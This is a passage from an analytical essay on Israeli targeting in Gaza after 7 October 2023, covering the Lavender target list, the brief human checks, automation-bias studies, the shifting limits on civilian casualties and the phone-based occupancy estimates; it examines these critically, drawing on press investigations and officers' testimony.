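Superiors explicitly demanded more targets. One of +972 Magazine's sources said a senior intelligence officer told his officers after 7 October to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible. B., whose superiors shouted at his unit for targets, said people around him were frustrated that the army was not attacking enough, at a time when a thousand Gazans could die in a day.

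The pressure affected people even when nobody was shouting at them. Another of Abraham's sources said that one day, "totally of my own accord", he added about 1,200 people to the software that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had gone down. This made sense to him at the time, but later seemed a serious decision. He said that fairly junior officers could make such decisions, and he did not mention anyone reviewing his.

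*Why human agency is still central* argues that rapid target generation creates a need for rapid authorisation, but that is true only if the army has to strike the targets as fast as the software produces them. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The Post reports that the army's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war. If they had split the list evenly, each would have finished in 41 minutes. At an hour per name, each would have needed about 123 hours, or 15 eight-hour shifts.

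This is a best case, since many of the 300 were not analysts, and those who were also had to vet the Gospel's proposals. If only 100 of them had worked on the list, an hour per name would have meant 46 shifts each. The army could not have done this in October 2023 while bombing at the rate it did, but it could have finished by December, or checked a shorter list by November. At B.'s own figures of fifty names a day and 20 seconds each, the checks took 17 minutes a day. At five minutes each, they would have taken a little over four hours. He may well have had other duties, but a somewhat better check would not have taken an enormous amount of time.

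### The officers' defence

Some of the officers who describe this check also defend it, which makes their description more credible because they have little reason to exaggerate how brief the check was. According to *+972 and Local Call*, a profile by the investigative journalism network GIJN, Abraham's sources are either whistleblowers or people who speak openly because they feel that everything done in this war is justified.

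One intelligence source told Abraham that an officer's time was worth spending on verification only if the target was a senior commander. For a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it", he said, and in war one accepts the machine's margin of error, including attacks on the wrong person. This is a reasonable way to allocate scarce analysts, since a mistake about a brigade commander wastes an operation that may have taken months to prepare, but it is a much weaker way to protect civilians. A mistaken identification can kill a family whatever the target's supposed rank, and the army gains less from a strike on a junior militant even when the identification is correct. One officer called junior militants "garbage targets" and was surprised that his superiors wanted him to bomb a house to kill a foot soldier.

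Junior operatives do most of the fighting, and Israeli troops were about to enter Gaza and meet thousands of them. An army that waited for a full file on each before attacking would lose more of its own soldiers. I think this justifies attacking junior fighters, and it may justify accepting some mistakes, but it does not explain why the army could not spend five minutes checking each one.

The old procedure required two sources, a senior officer and a lawyer, partly to correct for one person's anger. B. leaves this out when he prefers a statistical mechanism to a grieving soldier. Two of the Post's sources said that an audit of one of the army's language-processing tools found its predictions less accurate than a human officer's would have been. That tool was not Lavender, so the audit does not settle how Lavender compares with people, but it shows that the army could make such a comparison.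 B. also said, in the machine's favour, that its coldness "made it easier", but an officer who finds it easier to approve strikes is not necessarily approving the right ones.

B. says the check added nothing, which raises the question of why the army kept it. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. B.'s phrase "stamp of approval" fits that argument, but there is a more mundane explanation. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation from these systems, and checking whether the target was a woman was an easy way to remove some obvious mistakes while doing so.

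### Experiments on deference to automated advice

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. In the experiment closest to this case, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), volunteers in a simulated drone mission saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say from memory which one a particular image showed. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and the volunteers could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their answer. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

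Those volunteers had no expertise and very little information, so deferring to the robot was not foolish. Radiologists have both training and an image to examine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 percent to about 45 percent. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled the experts on many scans they would probably have read correctly on their own.

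Training in the technology matters too. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew a lot. If soldiers are like the public, the poorly trained ones whom the Post's source saw using Lavender may have been the most likely to rely on it too much.

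None of this explains the 20-second check, because the people in these experiments had to judge whether the advice was right and were free to reject it. By his account, B.'s protocol required him only to check that the target was a man, so even a perfectly sceptical officer following it would have passed the same names. The experiments also had no superiors shouting for targets, no recent bereavement and no real deaths, and it is hard to say whether those would make people more or less likely to accept the advice.

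The research is more useful for understanding the stage before the protocol changed, and what would happen if the army restored a full review. B. and his colleagues checked Lavender's answers, found them mostly right and stopped checking. At 90 percent accuracy, a checker confirms nine names for every one he should reject, which makes it easy to stop looking carefully. An analyst who sees the score before opening the file may also let it influence how he reads the file, as the radiologists seem to have done with their scans. Giving officers more time would therefore remove only some of the mistakes. Asking them to reach a view from the raw intelligence before they see the score would probably remove more, but would lose most of the speed for which the army built the system.

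## The number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill

According to B., once he had heard a man's voice, only the casualty limit could still prevent a strike. Commanders set that limit for a whole class of targets at once, so by changing it they could change how many houses the air force was allowed to bomb, without anyone adding a name to a list or reopening a file.

### How one number released many strikes

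One source told +972 Magazine in 2023 that when the general directive becomes "Collateral Damage 5", officers may strike every target whose file gives an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. Only this source described the directive in those words, but the five sources who confirmed that the files contain an estimate also said that the army uses degrees of collateral damage to decide whether it can attack a home.

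The New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) lists the same degrees as four levels in the army's protocols. Level Zero forbids soldiers to put any civilian at risk, Level One allows up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to 20. "Collateral Damage 5" is therefore another name for Level One.

How much a change of level matters depends on how the estimates are spread across the files, which nobody has published. The following figures are invented. Take 10,000 files on the homes of junior operatives. In 300 of them the estimate is zero, in 2,700 it is between one and five, in 4,000 between six and ten, in 2,000 between 11 and 15, and in 700 between 16 and 20. The last 300 are above 20. Using the middle of each band as the typical estimate gives these totals:

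| Limit | Files officers may act on | Expected civilian deaths if the air force strikes them all | Average per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 8,100 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 7,000 | 40,100 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 9,000 | 66,100 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 9,700 | 78,700 | 8.1 |

Raising the limit from five to 15 triples the number of strikes that officers may carry out but multiplies the expected deaths by eight, because every added strike is deadlier than any the old limit allowed. The average stays well below the limit, so multiplying the limit by the number of targets overstates the likely deaths. Rachel Szor comes close to doing this when she tells Screen Daily that 40,000 targets with "at least 20" civilians each would mean killing everyone in Gaza. The officers describe 20 as a maximum, and even 40,000 strikes at that maximum would kill 800,000 people, about a third of the population.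 She is right, though, that a limit on each strike does not keep the total low when the list of targets is very long.

A low limit also affects when and how the army attacks. B. said that when the limit was five, officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home, so they had to wait until some of the family had gone out or find the man somewhere else. *The airstrikes we canceled*, a Times of Israel blog post by a reservist who served in the air force's planning and operations directorate, says planners also respond to a high estimate of civilian casualties by using a smaller bomb, changing its angle, sending a warning or canceling the strike. He calls the limit "a brake" and says it is not a quota. He is right compared with having no limit, but a limit of 20 still gave officers more freedom than they had usually had before the war, when many of them could not have struck a house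 with six civilians in it.

It is also somewhat unclear what the limit counts, because Kingsley writes in some places of civilians a strike may kill and in others of civilians it may endanger. If a bomb kills half the people in a building, a limit of 20 deaths allows a strike on a building with 40 civilians, but a limit of 20 people at risk does not. The two limits are nearly the same for a bomb that destroys the whole house. Age does not affect the count either. A., the other officer from a target operation room, said that the 20 civilians allowed for one junior operative could all be children.

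### The order of 7 October

In earlier fighting with Hamas, according to Kingsley, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk killing up to five, and the limit rarely rose to ten or more, although the strikes sometimes killed many more people than that. A security official who took part in those operations told +972 Magazine that he got approval to strike a house marked Collateral Damage 5 only when the army knew that a senior Hamas commander lived there.

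In 2002 the Israeli army bombed the home of Salah Shehade, then the head of Hamas's military wing, and killed 16 civilians along with him, including his wife, his daughter and 11 other children. After an uproar in Israel and abroad, the army chose a quarter-ton bomb in 2003 for a building where Hamas's top commanders were meeting, because it feared that a one-ton bomb would kill the civilians inside. The commanders escaped, including Mohammed Deif, who led the military wing when it attacked Israel twenty years later. Anyone who defends a high limit for senior commanders can cite the 2003 strike.

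That case is much harder to use in defence of the order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, some seven hours after the attack began. Kingsley writes that the order let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of militants and sites that had never been a priority in earlier wars, down to the lowest-ranking fighters. They could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, so Level Three, the top of the scale, became the standard. A mid-ranking officer could therefore risk killing more civilians to hit a foot soldier than had died with Shehade.

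The army also expanded its military targets to include lookouts and people suspected of changing money for Hamas. Officers needed a senior commander's approval only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic, and commanders regularly gave it.

This is the best-supported of the reported limits. The newspaper checked the military orders with officers who knew their content, though it does not say how many, and a senior officer told it why the leadership had issued this one. The military has acknowledged changing its rules but denies that its directives ever automatically approved strikes up to a fixed number of civilian deaths.

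### The reported limits by date

Most of the figures below come from the New York Times inquiry or from the officers in the Lavender investigation. The two undated rows come from the film "Naza". Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) prints the exchange about 500 civilians. The figures of 20 and 200 appear in the military's reply to the film, which Times of Israel military correspondent Fabian reported in *Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous*.

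| Period | Class of target | Limit | Who reportedly set it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Targets in general | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Not stated | Kingsley |
| From 1 p.m., 7 October 2023 | Military targets, including the lowest-ranking fighters | 20 a strike | Military high command | Kingsley, from an order that officers confirmed |
| First week of the war | Junior operatives | 15 | Not stated | Abraham: one officer (B.) |
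| First weeks, and most of A.'s service | Junior operatives | 20 | Not stated; A. says the army's international law department approved it | Abraham: one officer (A.) |
| 10:50 p.m. on 8 October to 10 October | All strikes in Gaza together | 500 a day | Military high command | Kingsley, from an order |
| From about 14 October | Junior operatives | 5, then higher again (no date or figure) | Not stated | Abraham: one officer (B.) |
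| 17 October | Ayman Nofal, brigade commander | About 300 | "The army" | Abraham: one source |
| Late October | Ibrahim Biari, senior commander | More than 100 | Senior generals or, sometimes, political leaders | Kingsley: three officers |
| From 5 November | Low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry | 10 without special permission | Military leadership | Kingsley |
| 2 December | Wisam Farhat, battalion commander | More than 100 | Not stated | Abraham: one officer (B.) |
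| By late January 2024 | Nearly all targets except the most senior commanders | Probably 10 without special permission | Not stated | Kingsley |
| No date | Junior operatives; senior commanders | 20; 200 | "Official orders", for the 20 | "Naza", as reported by Fabian; the military denies both |
| No date | One target, not named | 500 | Not stated | One interviewee in "Naza", quoted by Ynet; the military denies it |

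Unlike the other rows, those that name a single commander record approvals for individual strikes. It is uncertain whether those approvals followed a standing limit for senior men.

### Where the officers disagree

A. and B. give different starting figures for junior operatives, 20 and 15 civilians respectively. The newspaper's evidence supports A.'s figure, and the army's scale has a level at 20 but not at 15. B. may have misremembered, or his superiors may have set their unit's limit below the maximum of 20 that the order allowed. The difference is small compared with the change from pre-war practice. In the invented example above, only 700 of 10,000 files fall between the two figures.

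B.'s statement that the limit fell to five after a week is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Kingsley reports no tightening of the limit on single strikes before 5 November, and A. said that the limit was 20 for most of the time he served and came down only later. A. and B. both worked in target operation rooms, so neither was obviously in a better position to know. Five is one of the levels on the scale, and a commander may have imposed it for a time on a part of the operation that B. saw and A. did not.

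B. does not say when the limit rose again. The army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about a week after the fall he describes. With a limit of five, officers could have bombed only a minority of the family homes on those lists at night. If his account is right, commanders would have had to raise the limit at about the time they approved the lists, or soon afterwards, to bomb those homes in large numbers.

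B. also said that the limit of 15 did little to restrain officers while it was in force. He told Abraham that in the first week they attacked "almost without considering collateral damage" and did not really count the people in each house, because they could not tell who was at home. He remembered restrictions beginning only when the limit dropped to five. A limit depends on the accuracy of the estimate that officers compare with it, and it has no effect if nobody makes an estimate.

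E. said that the mass bombing took place only in the first week or two, while A. remembers a permissive policy for most of his service. Both accounts can be true, because E. was describing the strikes and A. the limit on civilian deaths. Officers could have kept the authority to kill 20 civilians along with a junior operative after the army had largely stopped bombing such men. By the newspaper's dates, the limit of 20 was in force for 29 days, about twice the longest period that E. gives for the mass bombing.

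### The daily total

On the evening of 8 October the high command issued another order, which allowed strikes on military targets in Gaza to endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. It was the only reported limit on the total across all strikes. Officials told the New York Times that the order was a precaution, meant to cap the number of strikes in a day. Michael Schmitt, a West Point scholar whom the newspaper consulted, thought that mid-ranking officers might treat it as a quota they had to reach.

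Two days later the army removed the daily total, and officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal. A daily total of 500 civilians allows 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. The army says it hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, about 537 a day, so the total would have allowed an average of slightly less than one civilian per target. An army could stay within that total if most of its targets were empty launch sites or buildings it had evacuated, but not if it was bombing the homes of junior operatives in large numbers.

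Gaza's authorities reported 14,800 deaths by the ceasefire of late November, or about 310 a day, fighters included. At that rate, the army might have stayed within the daily limit on most days. The comparison is rough, because the limit applied to civilians whom officers expected to endanger, while the death toll is a count of bodies that leaves out many people still under the rubble. The limit would have mattered most on the deadliest days. According to Kingsley, the authorities occasionally reported more than 500 deaths in a day, though it was unclear how many were civilians or whether all of them had died that day.

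Removing the daily total also left no reported limit that would tighten as the list of targets grew. Under a daily total, each strike on a home uses up part of the allowance, so commanders have to choose which targets are worth it. With only a limit on each strike, a strike on the thousandth junior operative needs no more authority than a strike on the first. Officers therefore did not have to rank by importance the tens of thousands of names that Lavender supplied, although shortages of bombs and aircraft still forced some choices.

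### Strikes on senior commanders

The reported numbers are several times higher for senior commanders. In November 2023, +972 Magazine reported that the military command knowingly approved killing hundreds of civilians in an attempt to kill one unnamed top Hamas commander. One of its sources said the number of civilian deaths permitted for a senior official had risen from dozens in earlier operations to hundreds.

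On 17 October 2023 the air force bombed the Bureij refugee camp and killed its target, Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. A source told Abraham that the army had authorised the killing of about 300 civilians and had only an imprecise location for Nofal. A resident said that the attack destroyed 16 to 18 houses. A paramedic counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day, and residents spent five days pulling out the dead and injured. This may be the unnamed strike in the magazine's earlier article, in which case sources have described one fewer strike with an approval in the hundreds.

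The strike targeting Wisam Farhat, commander of the Shuja'iya Battalion, took place on 2 December. B. said he and his colleagues knew it would kill more than 100 civilians, which crossed a red line for him. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem reported that the bombing destroyed dozens of buildings, killed dozens of people and buried hundreds under the ruins. One resident found 11 members of his family dead.

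Separately from Abraham's reporting, four officers told the New York Times that the army occasionally permitted strikes on a handful of Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them cited the attack that killed Ibrahim Biari in northern Gaza in late October. Airwars estimates that it killed at least 125 other people. Two separate groups of witnesses have therefore described approvals above 100, but only one person gave the figure of 300 for Nofal.

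Accounts differ on how commanders arrived at these numbers. D., one of Abraham's officers, described a calculation of "how many for a brigade commander, how many for a battalion commander", which implies a fixed scale by rank. Kingsley describes something closer to individual decisions, in which senior generals and sometimes politicians had to approve each strike. Both could be true if generals worked from a scale when they decided. The approvals for Nofal and Farhat follow rank, with a higher figure for the brigade commander, but two cases are too few to confirm a scale.

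Poor information about a target's location could also raise the number. One of Abraham's sources said that senior commanders often hide in tunnels under civilian buildings. A military intelligence source said in +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* that it is hard to pinpoint a target inside a tunnel, "so you attack a [wide] radius". If officers know only that a commander is somewhere under a block, they bomb the block, and the estimate includes everyone who lives there, so they need approval for more civilian deaths. They are also more likely to miss him. The magazine found at least three major strikes in which the army dropped several bunker-buster bombs and killed scores of civilians without killing the target.

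### The later tightening

On 5 November 2023, the army's leadership lowered the limit, requiring officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. In the invented example, lowering the limit from 20 to ten removes 28 percent of the strikes and 49 percent of the expected deaths, so the change could have substantially reduced deaths. The exception for threats to infantry may have weakened the new limit considerably. Israeli troops were fighting in northern Gaza by then, and nobody has reported how officers decided which militants threatened them.

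Kingsley writes that by late January 2024, officers needed special permission for nearly all "such deadly strikes", apart from those on the most senior Hamas commanders. The wording is ambiguous, because he adds that mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer. He most likely means that the army extended the limit of ten from low-ranking militants to nearly every kind of target. Strikes on senior commanders must still have needed approval, since four officers said that generals or politicians had to approve them.

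The ordinary limit for a strike approved by a mid-ranking officer became ten civilian deaths, a number the army had rarely allowed before the war. In a December 2024 inquiry, The New York Times described the rules as still far looser than the pre-war ones.

### The testimony in "Naza"

Soldiers would call a strike that killed 15 civilians "15 Naza", according to The National's *Naza review* (2026). One interviewee in the film says that 20 became "a benchmark". GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) also quotes him as saying that his unit killed low-ranking Hamas members "without a second thought" and that "they were official orders".

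This agrees with A. and with the order the New York Times described. But the man may be an officer Abraham had already quoted, so his testimony may not independently confirm the figure.

In *NAZA* (2026), a film review for Time Out, John Bleasdale writes that the limit of 20 was soon "done away with", which conflicts with the newspaper's chronology. If he means that commanders abandoned the limit on each strike, no other report supports him, and the order of 5 November contradicts him for low-ranking militants. He may be describing the end of the daily total on 10 October or a collapse of discipline in some units, but his one sentence on the subject is not enough to tell.

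The film's most disputed number is 500. Ynet prints an exchange in which the interviewer asks the man for the highest number he remembers anyone approving for a single strike. He replies that he cannot say how many people died, because "they never check that, but there was approval for 500". He gives no date, place or target. The National attributes both this figure and the benchmark of 20 to the same man.

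The military calls the claim "completely false" and says it never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill anywhere near 500 civilians. It argues that the directors could not have verified the claim, and that intelligence staff see only the early stages of planning and could mistake a preliminary estimate for a final decision. The directors reply, according to GreatReporter, that their sources included people who took part in final authorisations. They say they checked the testimony against classified documents and spoke to more than 100 people familiar with the systems, including senior commanders. Since they have not published the documents, the only public evidence for the claim is still one witness's testimony.

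The daily total in the order of 8 October was also 500. The man who remembered an approval for 500 might have been thinking of that order, although the interviewer asked him specifically about a single strike and nothing else suggests that he confused the two. The next highest figure for one strike, the 300 for Nofal, also has only one source. The military's statement leaves unclear whether 300 would count as "anything near" 500.

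### Why commanders changed the limits

People in the army attribute the order of 7 October to fear. A senior officer told the New York Times that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. Gunmen were still fighting inside southern Israel, and Israel's leaders expected Hamas's allies in Lebanon to invade. That is a serious argument for hitting rocket launchers, headquarters and reinforcements at once, even if many civilians would be killed. It is a weaker argument for bombing a junior fighter asleep at home three weeks later, when the fighting inside Israel was over but the same limit still applied.

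All six of Abraham's sources said that the massacres of 7 October had greatly influenced the limits. B. recalled a "painful and vindictive" atmosphere. D. spoke of "hysteria in the professional ranks" but said nobody explicitly told them that the goal was revenge. When Abraham asked A. for the security rationale behind the limit of 20, he answered "lethality". Five senior officers told the New York Times that the mood was "harbu darbu", Hebrew slang for attacking an enemy without restraint. The newspaper also found commanders who tried hard to keep to the old standards.

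A shortage of targets cannot explain the first change. When the leadership issued the order, the air force had barely begun on its prewar target bank, which Kingsley reports it largely used up within days. The order probably contributed to the shortage, because the army now considered tens of thousands of low-ranking men legitimate targets before anyone had identified them. Intelligence units then came under intense pressure to find them, and five officers said superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a set number of targets each day. The higher limit also made Lavender's lists far more useful, because an air force that may not risk harming any civilian has little use for a list of junior operatives' homes.

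Pressure for targets better explains why the limit rose after B.'s week or more at five civilians. He said that the lower limit "made it really difficult for us to attack", then said that commanders raised it again. He does not say that this was why they raised it, but he also described superiors shouting for targets and officers lowering Lavender's rating cut-off when they ran short of targets. If commanders loosened both numbers for the same reason, each change would have increased the effect of the other, because a lower cut-off put more houses on the list and a higher limit let officers bomb a larger share of them. B. gives no reason for the earlier fall to five.

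The November tightening came amid a global outcry and as Israel was beginning to conserve ammunition, according to Kingsley, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Abraham's sources said American pressure was part of the reason the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk by the spring of 2024. The pressure did not apply equally to every class of target. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reports that in strikes against senior commanders, the army authorised civilian deaths in "triple-digit numbers" while keeping in close contact with American officials about the expected casualty figures.

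E. said the mass strikes ended mainly because of "a munitions economy", as the army feared a war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The newspaper's figures fit this. Israel dropped or fired nearly 15,000 munitions a month on Gaza in October and November 2023, and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. A shortage of bombs would explain fewer strikes, but it does not by itself explain why commanders would require special permission to kill more than ten civilians. The outcry and the American pressure explain that better.

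By the spring of 2024 Israeli strikes had destroyed or damaged most of the homes in Gaza, and almost the whole population had fled. Abraham's sources also said that the army could therefore no longer rely on databases that linked a man to a house, whatever the casualty limit.

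## Finding people at home, estimating deaths, and what strikes did

One order could raise the casualty limit for a whole class of targets, but the air force still needed a place to bomb each man on the list. According to Abraham's sources, that place was usually his home. The army could link almost everyone in Gaza to a private house, so its surveillance systems could match names to addresses automatically, and analysts did not have to find out where each man trained or fought. A. said officers bombed men in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option", because it was much easier.

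The officers do not dispute that Hamas fights from inside civilian buildings, but they said that when the army struck listed men, it chose to bomb family houses where no military activity was taking place.

### "Where's Daddy?" and the 1,200 names

Where's Daddy? was one of several tracking programs, and the only one that Abraham names. The programs followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when someone entered their family home, which the officer then marked for bombing. One source called the method "broad hunting". Officers copied names from the lists that the target systems produced, pasted them into the tracker and waited to see whom they could kill.

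The early lists were narrower. In the first two weeks, the sources said, officers put several thousand names on them, covering Hamas's special forces unit (the Nukhba), Hamas's anti-tank fighters, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Few people would dispute that the Nukhba and the anti-tank crews were fighters. Later, one source said, officers added "everyone" Lavender had marked. He said this change came in the weeks when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, a time he considered less dangerous for bystanders because fewer civilians remained in the north.

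One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracker on his own initiative, equal to about three percent of Lavender's list at its peak. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in ten of them came home to a house within the casualty limit, and the estimates for those houses averaged five civilian deaths. His decision would have led to 120 strikes and 600 expected civilian deaths.

After a name was added to the tracker, an officer still had to check that the target was a man and look at the casualty estimate before a strike. But the junior operatives' files contained little information, and B. said that as soon as a marked man was at home "he immediately became a target". On that account, the choice of whom to track largely determined who would be targeted. Only one man has described the 1,200 names, and nobody has confirmed how many of those people the air force bombed.

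The alert was only as accurate as the phone location it relied on. Human Rights Watch says phones are commonly located either by estimating their rough position from the cell towers they connect to or by obtaining their GPS data. The organisation considers neither method accurate enough for a precision attack, and locating a phone does not prove who is carrying it. In a crowded neighbourhood, an error of a few dozen metres is enough to identify the wrong house. The tracker may have used other signals, but nobody has described them.

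### The choice of bomb

Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs, which soldiers call "dumb" bombs, to attack the junior operatives Lavender had marked. C. explained, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". Guided bombs were also scarce. Another source said he had personally authorised strikes on hundreds of private homes of alleged junior operatives.

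Under this rule, whether a junior operative's neighbours lived or died depended partly on the height of their building. To kill him in a high-rise without bringing down the whole tower, the air force needed an expensive "floor bomb", which does most of its damage on one storey. The army did not want to use one on a junior operative, so it left him alone. If he lived in a building of a few floors, officers could destroy it with everyone inside.

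The choice of bomb also determined how much the casualty limit mattered. In a four-storey house with five civilians on each floor, a floor bomb would put about five people at risk and an unguided bomb all 20. Under a limit of five, officers would have to use the expensive floor bomb or call off the strike, but under a limit of 20 they could use the cheap unguided one. The higher limit thus let the army save its guided munitions for other targets by putting the people on the other three floors at risk.

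In December 2023 CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45 percent of the munitions the Israeli air force had used in Gaza were unguided. The military responded that it was devoting "vast resources" to minimising harm to civilians. The estimate gives some support to the officers' account that unguided munitions were widely used, but it covers every kind of target, so it doesn't show whose homes they hit.

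Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024), a summary of the New York Times inquiry, reports that the army also cut back on "roof knocks", small warning shots meant to make people leave a building. Such warnings can also let the targeted person escape. The Forward, citing the same inquiry, describes a senior commander of Islamic Jihad who escaped an attempt on his life in 2014 after the army warned civilians. The strike that killed him in this war came without a warning and also killed 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

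### How the army estimated who was inside

In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house before the air force bombed it, and they recorded the likely number of deaths in the target file. +972 Magazine's sources said in November 2023 that the army knew this number in advance. The officers in the Lavender investigation said that after 7 October the army largely abandoned these checks and used software to count the occupants instead.

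These accounts lead to two different accusations, that the army killed civilians it had counted and that it did not know how many were there. Each may be true of different houses. A commander's home that had been in the target bank for years probably had a carefully checked file, while there was no time to prepare one for a junior operative whom Israel had never followed.

The New York Times inquiry reached the same conclusion about the software from a much larger group of witnesses. A Reuters summary on the news site Nukta describes a "crude statistical model". Ynet reports that the model relied mainly on cellular activity, and Israel Hayom reports that it replaced the detailed surveillance of earlier campaigns. The use of a rough statistical estimate is therefore one of the better-supported parts of the account, although its exact formula remains secret.

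Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the method, sets out the calculation. The army divides Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. An automatic system estimates how many phones are active in a sector and compares phone and Wi-Fi use with the level before the war, which gives the share of residents who are still there. Officers then assume that the residents of a particular building left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector. In symbols, if *N* is the number of people who lived in the building before the war and *s* is the share of the sector's population that seems to remain, the casualty estimate *E* is

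*E* = *N* × *s*.

Abraham's sources said that the software calculated *N* from the size of the building and its list of residents, and that the results were not always whole numbers. A household of seven would count as 2.45 people in a sector where 35 percent of residents remained.

In a hypothetical case, ten people lived in a house before the war, and phone activity suggests that half the sector's residents have left. The software therefore estimates that five people are inside, which is within a casualty limit of five, so the officer may approve the strike. But the family never left, and five relatives whose own home is in ruins have moved in, so fifteen people are inside. The army's records would show that the strike complied with the limit. One source described an error of this kind, in which his unit bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together.

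The reported formula multiplies pre-war household size by phone activity, so a lower phone activity reading has the same effect as a higher casualty limit. The table shows the largest pre-war household whose estimated deaths would stay within the limit, calculated from that formula.

| Share of the sector believed to remain | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 people | 10 | 20 |
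| 50% | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 20% | 25 | 50 | 100 |

The tightening of 5 November 2023 may have ruled out fewer strikes than it seems to. By then the army had told more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and the casualty estimate for each house there would have been falling as its residents' phones disappeared from the network. Where half the residents seemed to have gone, commanders could halve the limit, from 20 to ten for example, and officers could still bomb the same houses.

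### Why the estimate probably ran low

The known faults in this estimate mostly make it too low, so they don't average out. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and Gaza's only power station stopped for lack of fuel. The system treats a phone with a dead battery as a person who has left. Human Rights Watch says damage to the phone network made the readings even less reliable, and warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area held few or no civilians.

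A subtler error comes from people without phones. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, fewer than one for every two residents. Comparing phone use with its pre-war level corrects for this if those who left and those who stayed were equally likely to own phones, but they probably were not. Muhammad Shehada, a political analyst from Gaza, told +972 Magazine that the people who remain even in areas under Israeli occupation include the elderly, people with disabilities and orphans with nobody to help them leave. These groups are also less likely to have phones.

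Families also tend to leave or stay together. In an article about an investigation into families with many dead, GIJN reports that extended families in Gaza sometimes occupy an entire building, and that homes took in displaced relatives from across the territory during the war. The Salem family lost at least 270 members. An NPR investigation, *One family. One attack. 132 names. A Gaza investigation* (Michigan Public, 2025), found that an October 2024 strike on one apartment building in northern Gaza killed 132 members of the Abu Naser family. Nobody has published the army's estimate for that building.

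The tracking software would have made the error worse. If a sector had 100 houses of ten people each and half the families left, the software would estimate five people in every house. The total of 500 would be right, but 50 houses would be empty and 50 would be full. Officers strike where the tracker has just shown a man coming home, and he is more likely to come home to a house where his family still lives. If 20 alerts all came from full houses, the software would estimate 100 people and the strikes would hit 200. Some men will have sent their families south and stayed behind, and the estimate for their houses would be too high. None of the published accounts mentions a correction for any of this.

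Some of the data may also have been old. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found that the Israeli military had published data on each of the 620 blocks, apparently by mistake, in the source code of its evacuation website. The data included the population, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops, the cumulative number of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families. The troop positions matched those of mid-November 2023, but the population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census.

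Just Security notes that over a quarter of Gaza's people were born in the past decade. If nobody died or moved out, a house with ten people in a census from a decade ago would hold about 13 today, so the estimate would be too low even before any adjustment for evacuation. It is not certain that the army used these figures for individual houses. Human Rights Watch could not confirm their origin or purpose, though they resemble the data that journalists had described as the basis for the evacuation map and the planning of attacks. The building-by-building lists that Abraham's sources mention may have been more recent. *Gaza* (2024) reports that the military had not answered the detailed questions Human Rights Watch sent it on 13 May.

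The evacuation map was designed to help direct civilians away from the fighting. Journalists who saw it in October 2023 described a screen in the southern command's headquarters that coloured each section by how far its residents had left. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told the New York Times that it was "not a 100 percent perfect system" but gave officers the information they needed to decide. In December, The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) described a control room in Beersheba where data analysts, lawyers and Arabic translators worked on moving civilians out of danger. An average sector had about 3,700 people before the war. Knowing that some 40 percent of them are still there helps an officer decide whether to send another warning, but the officer can tell very little from that figure about who is in one house.

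### The case for a statistical estimate

Statistical estimates can be more accurate than those of intelligence officers. Just Security gives an example from the Second World War, when Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from a small sample of captured and damaged German tanks to estimate monthly production at 246. Spies had estimated 1,400, and German records later showed 245. The example offers only limited support for the Israeli method, because the mathematicians were estimating a national total, in which errors could cancel out, while an officer deciding on a strike needs the number for one building.

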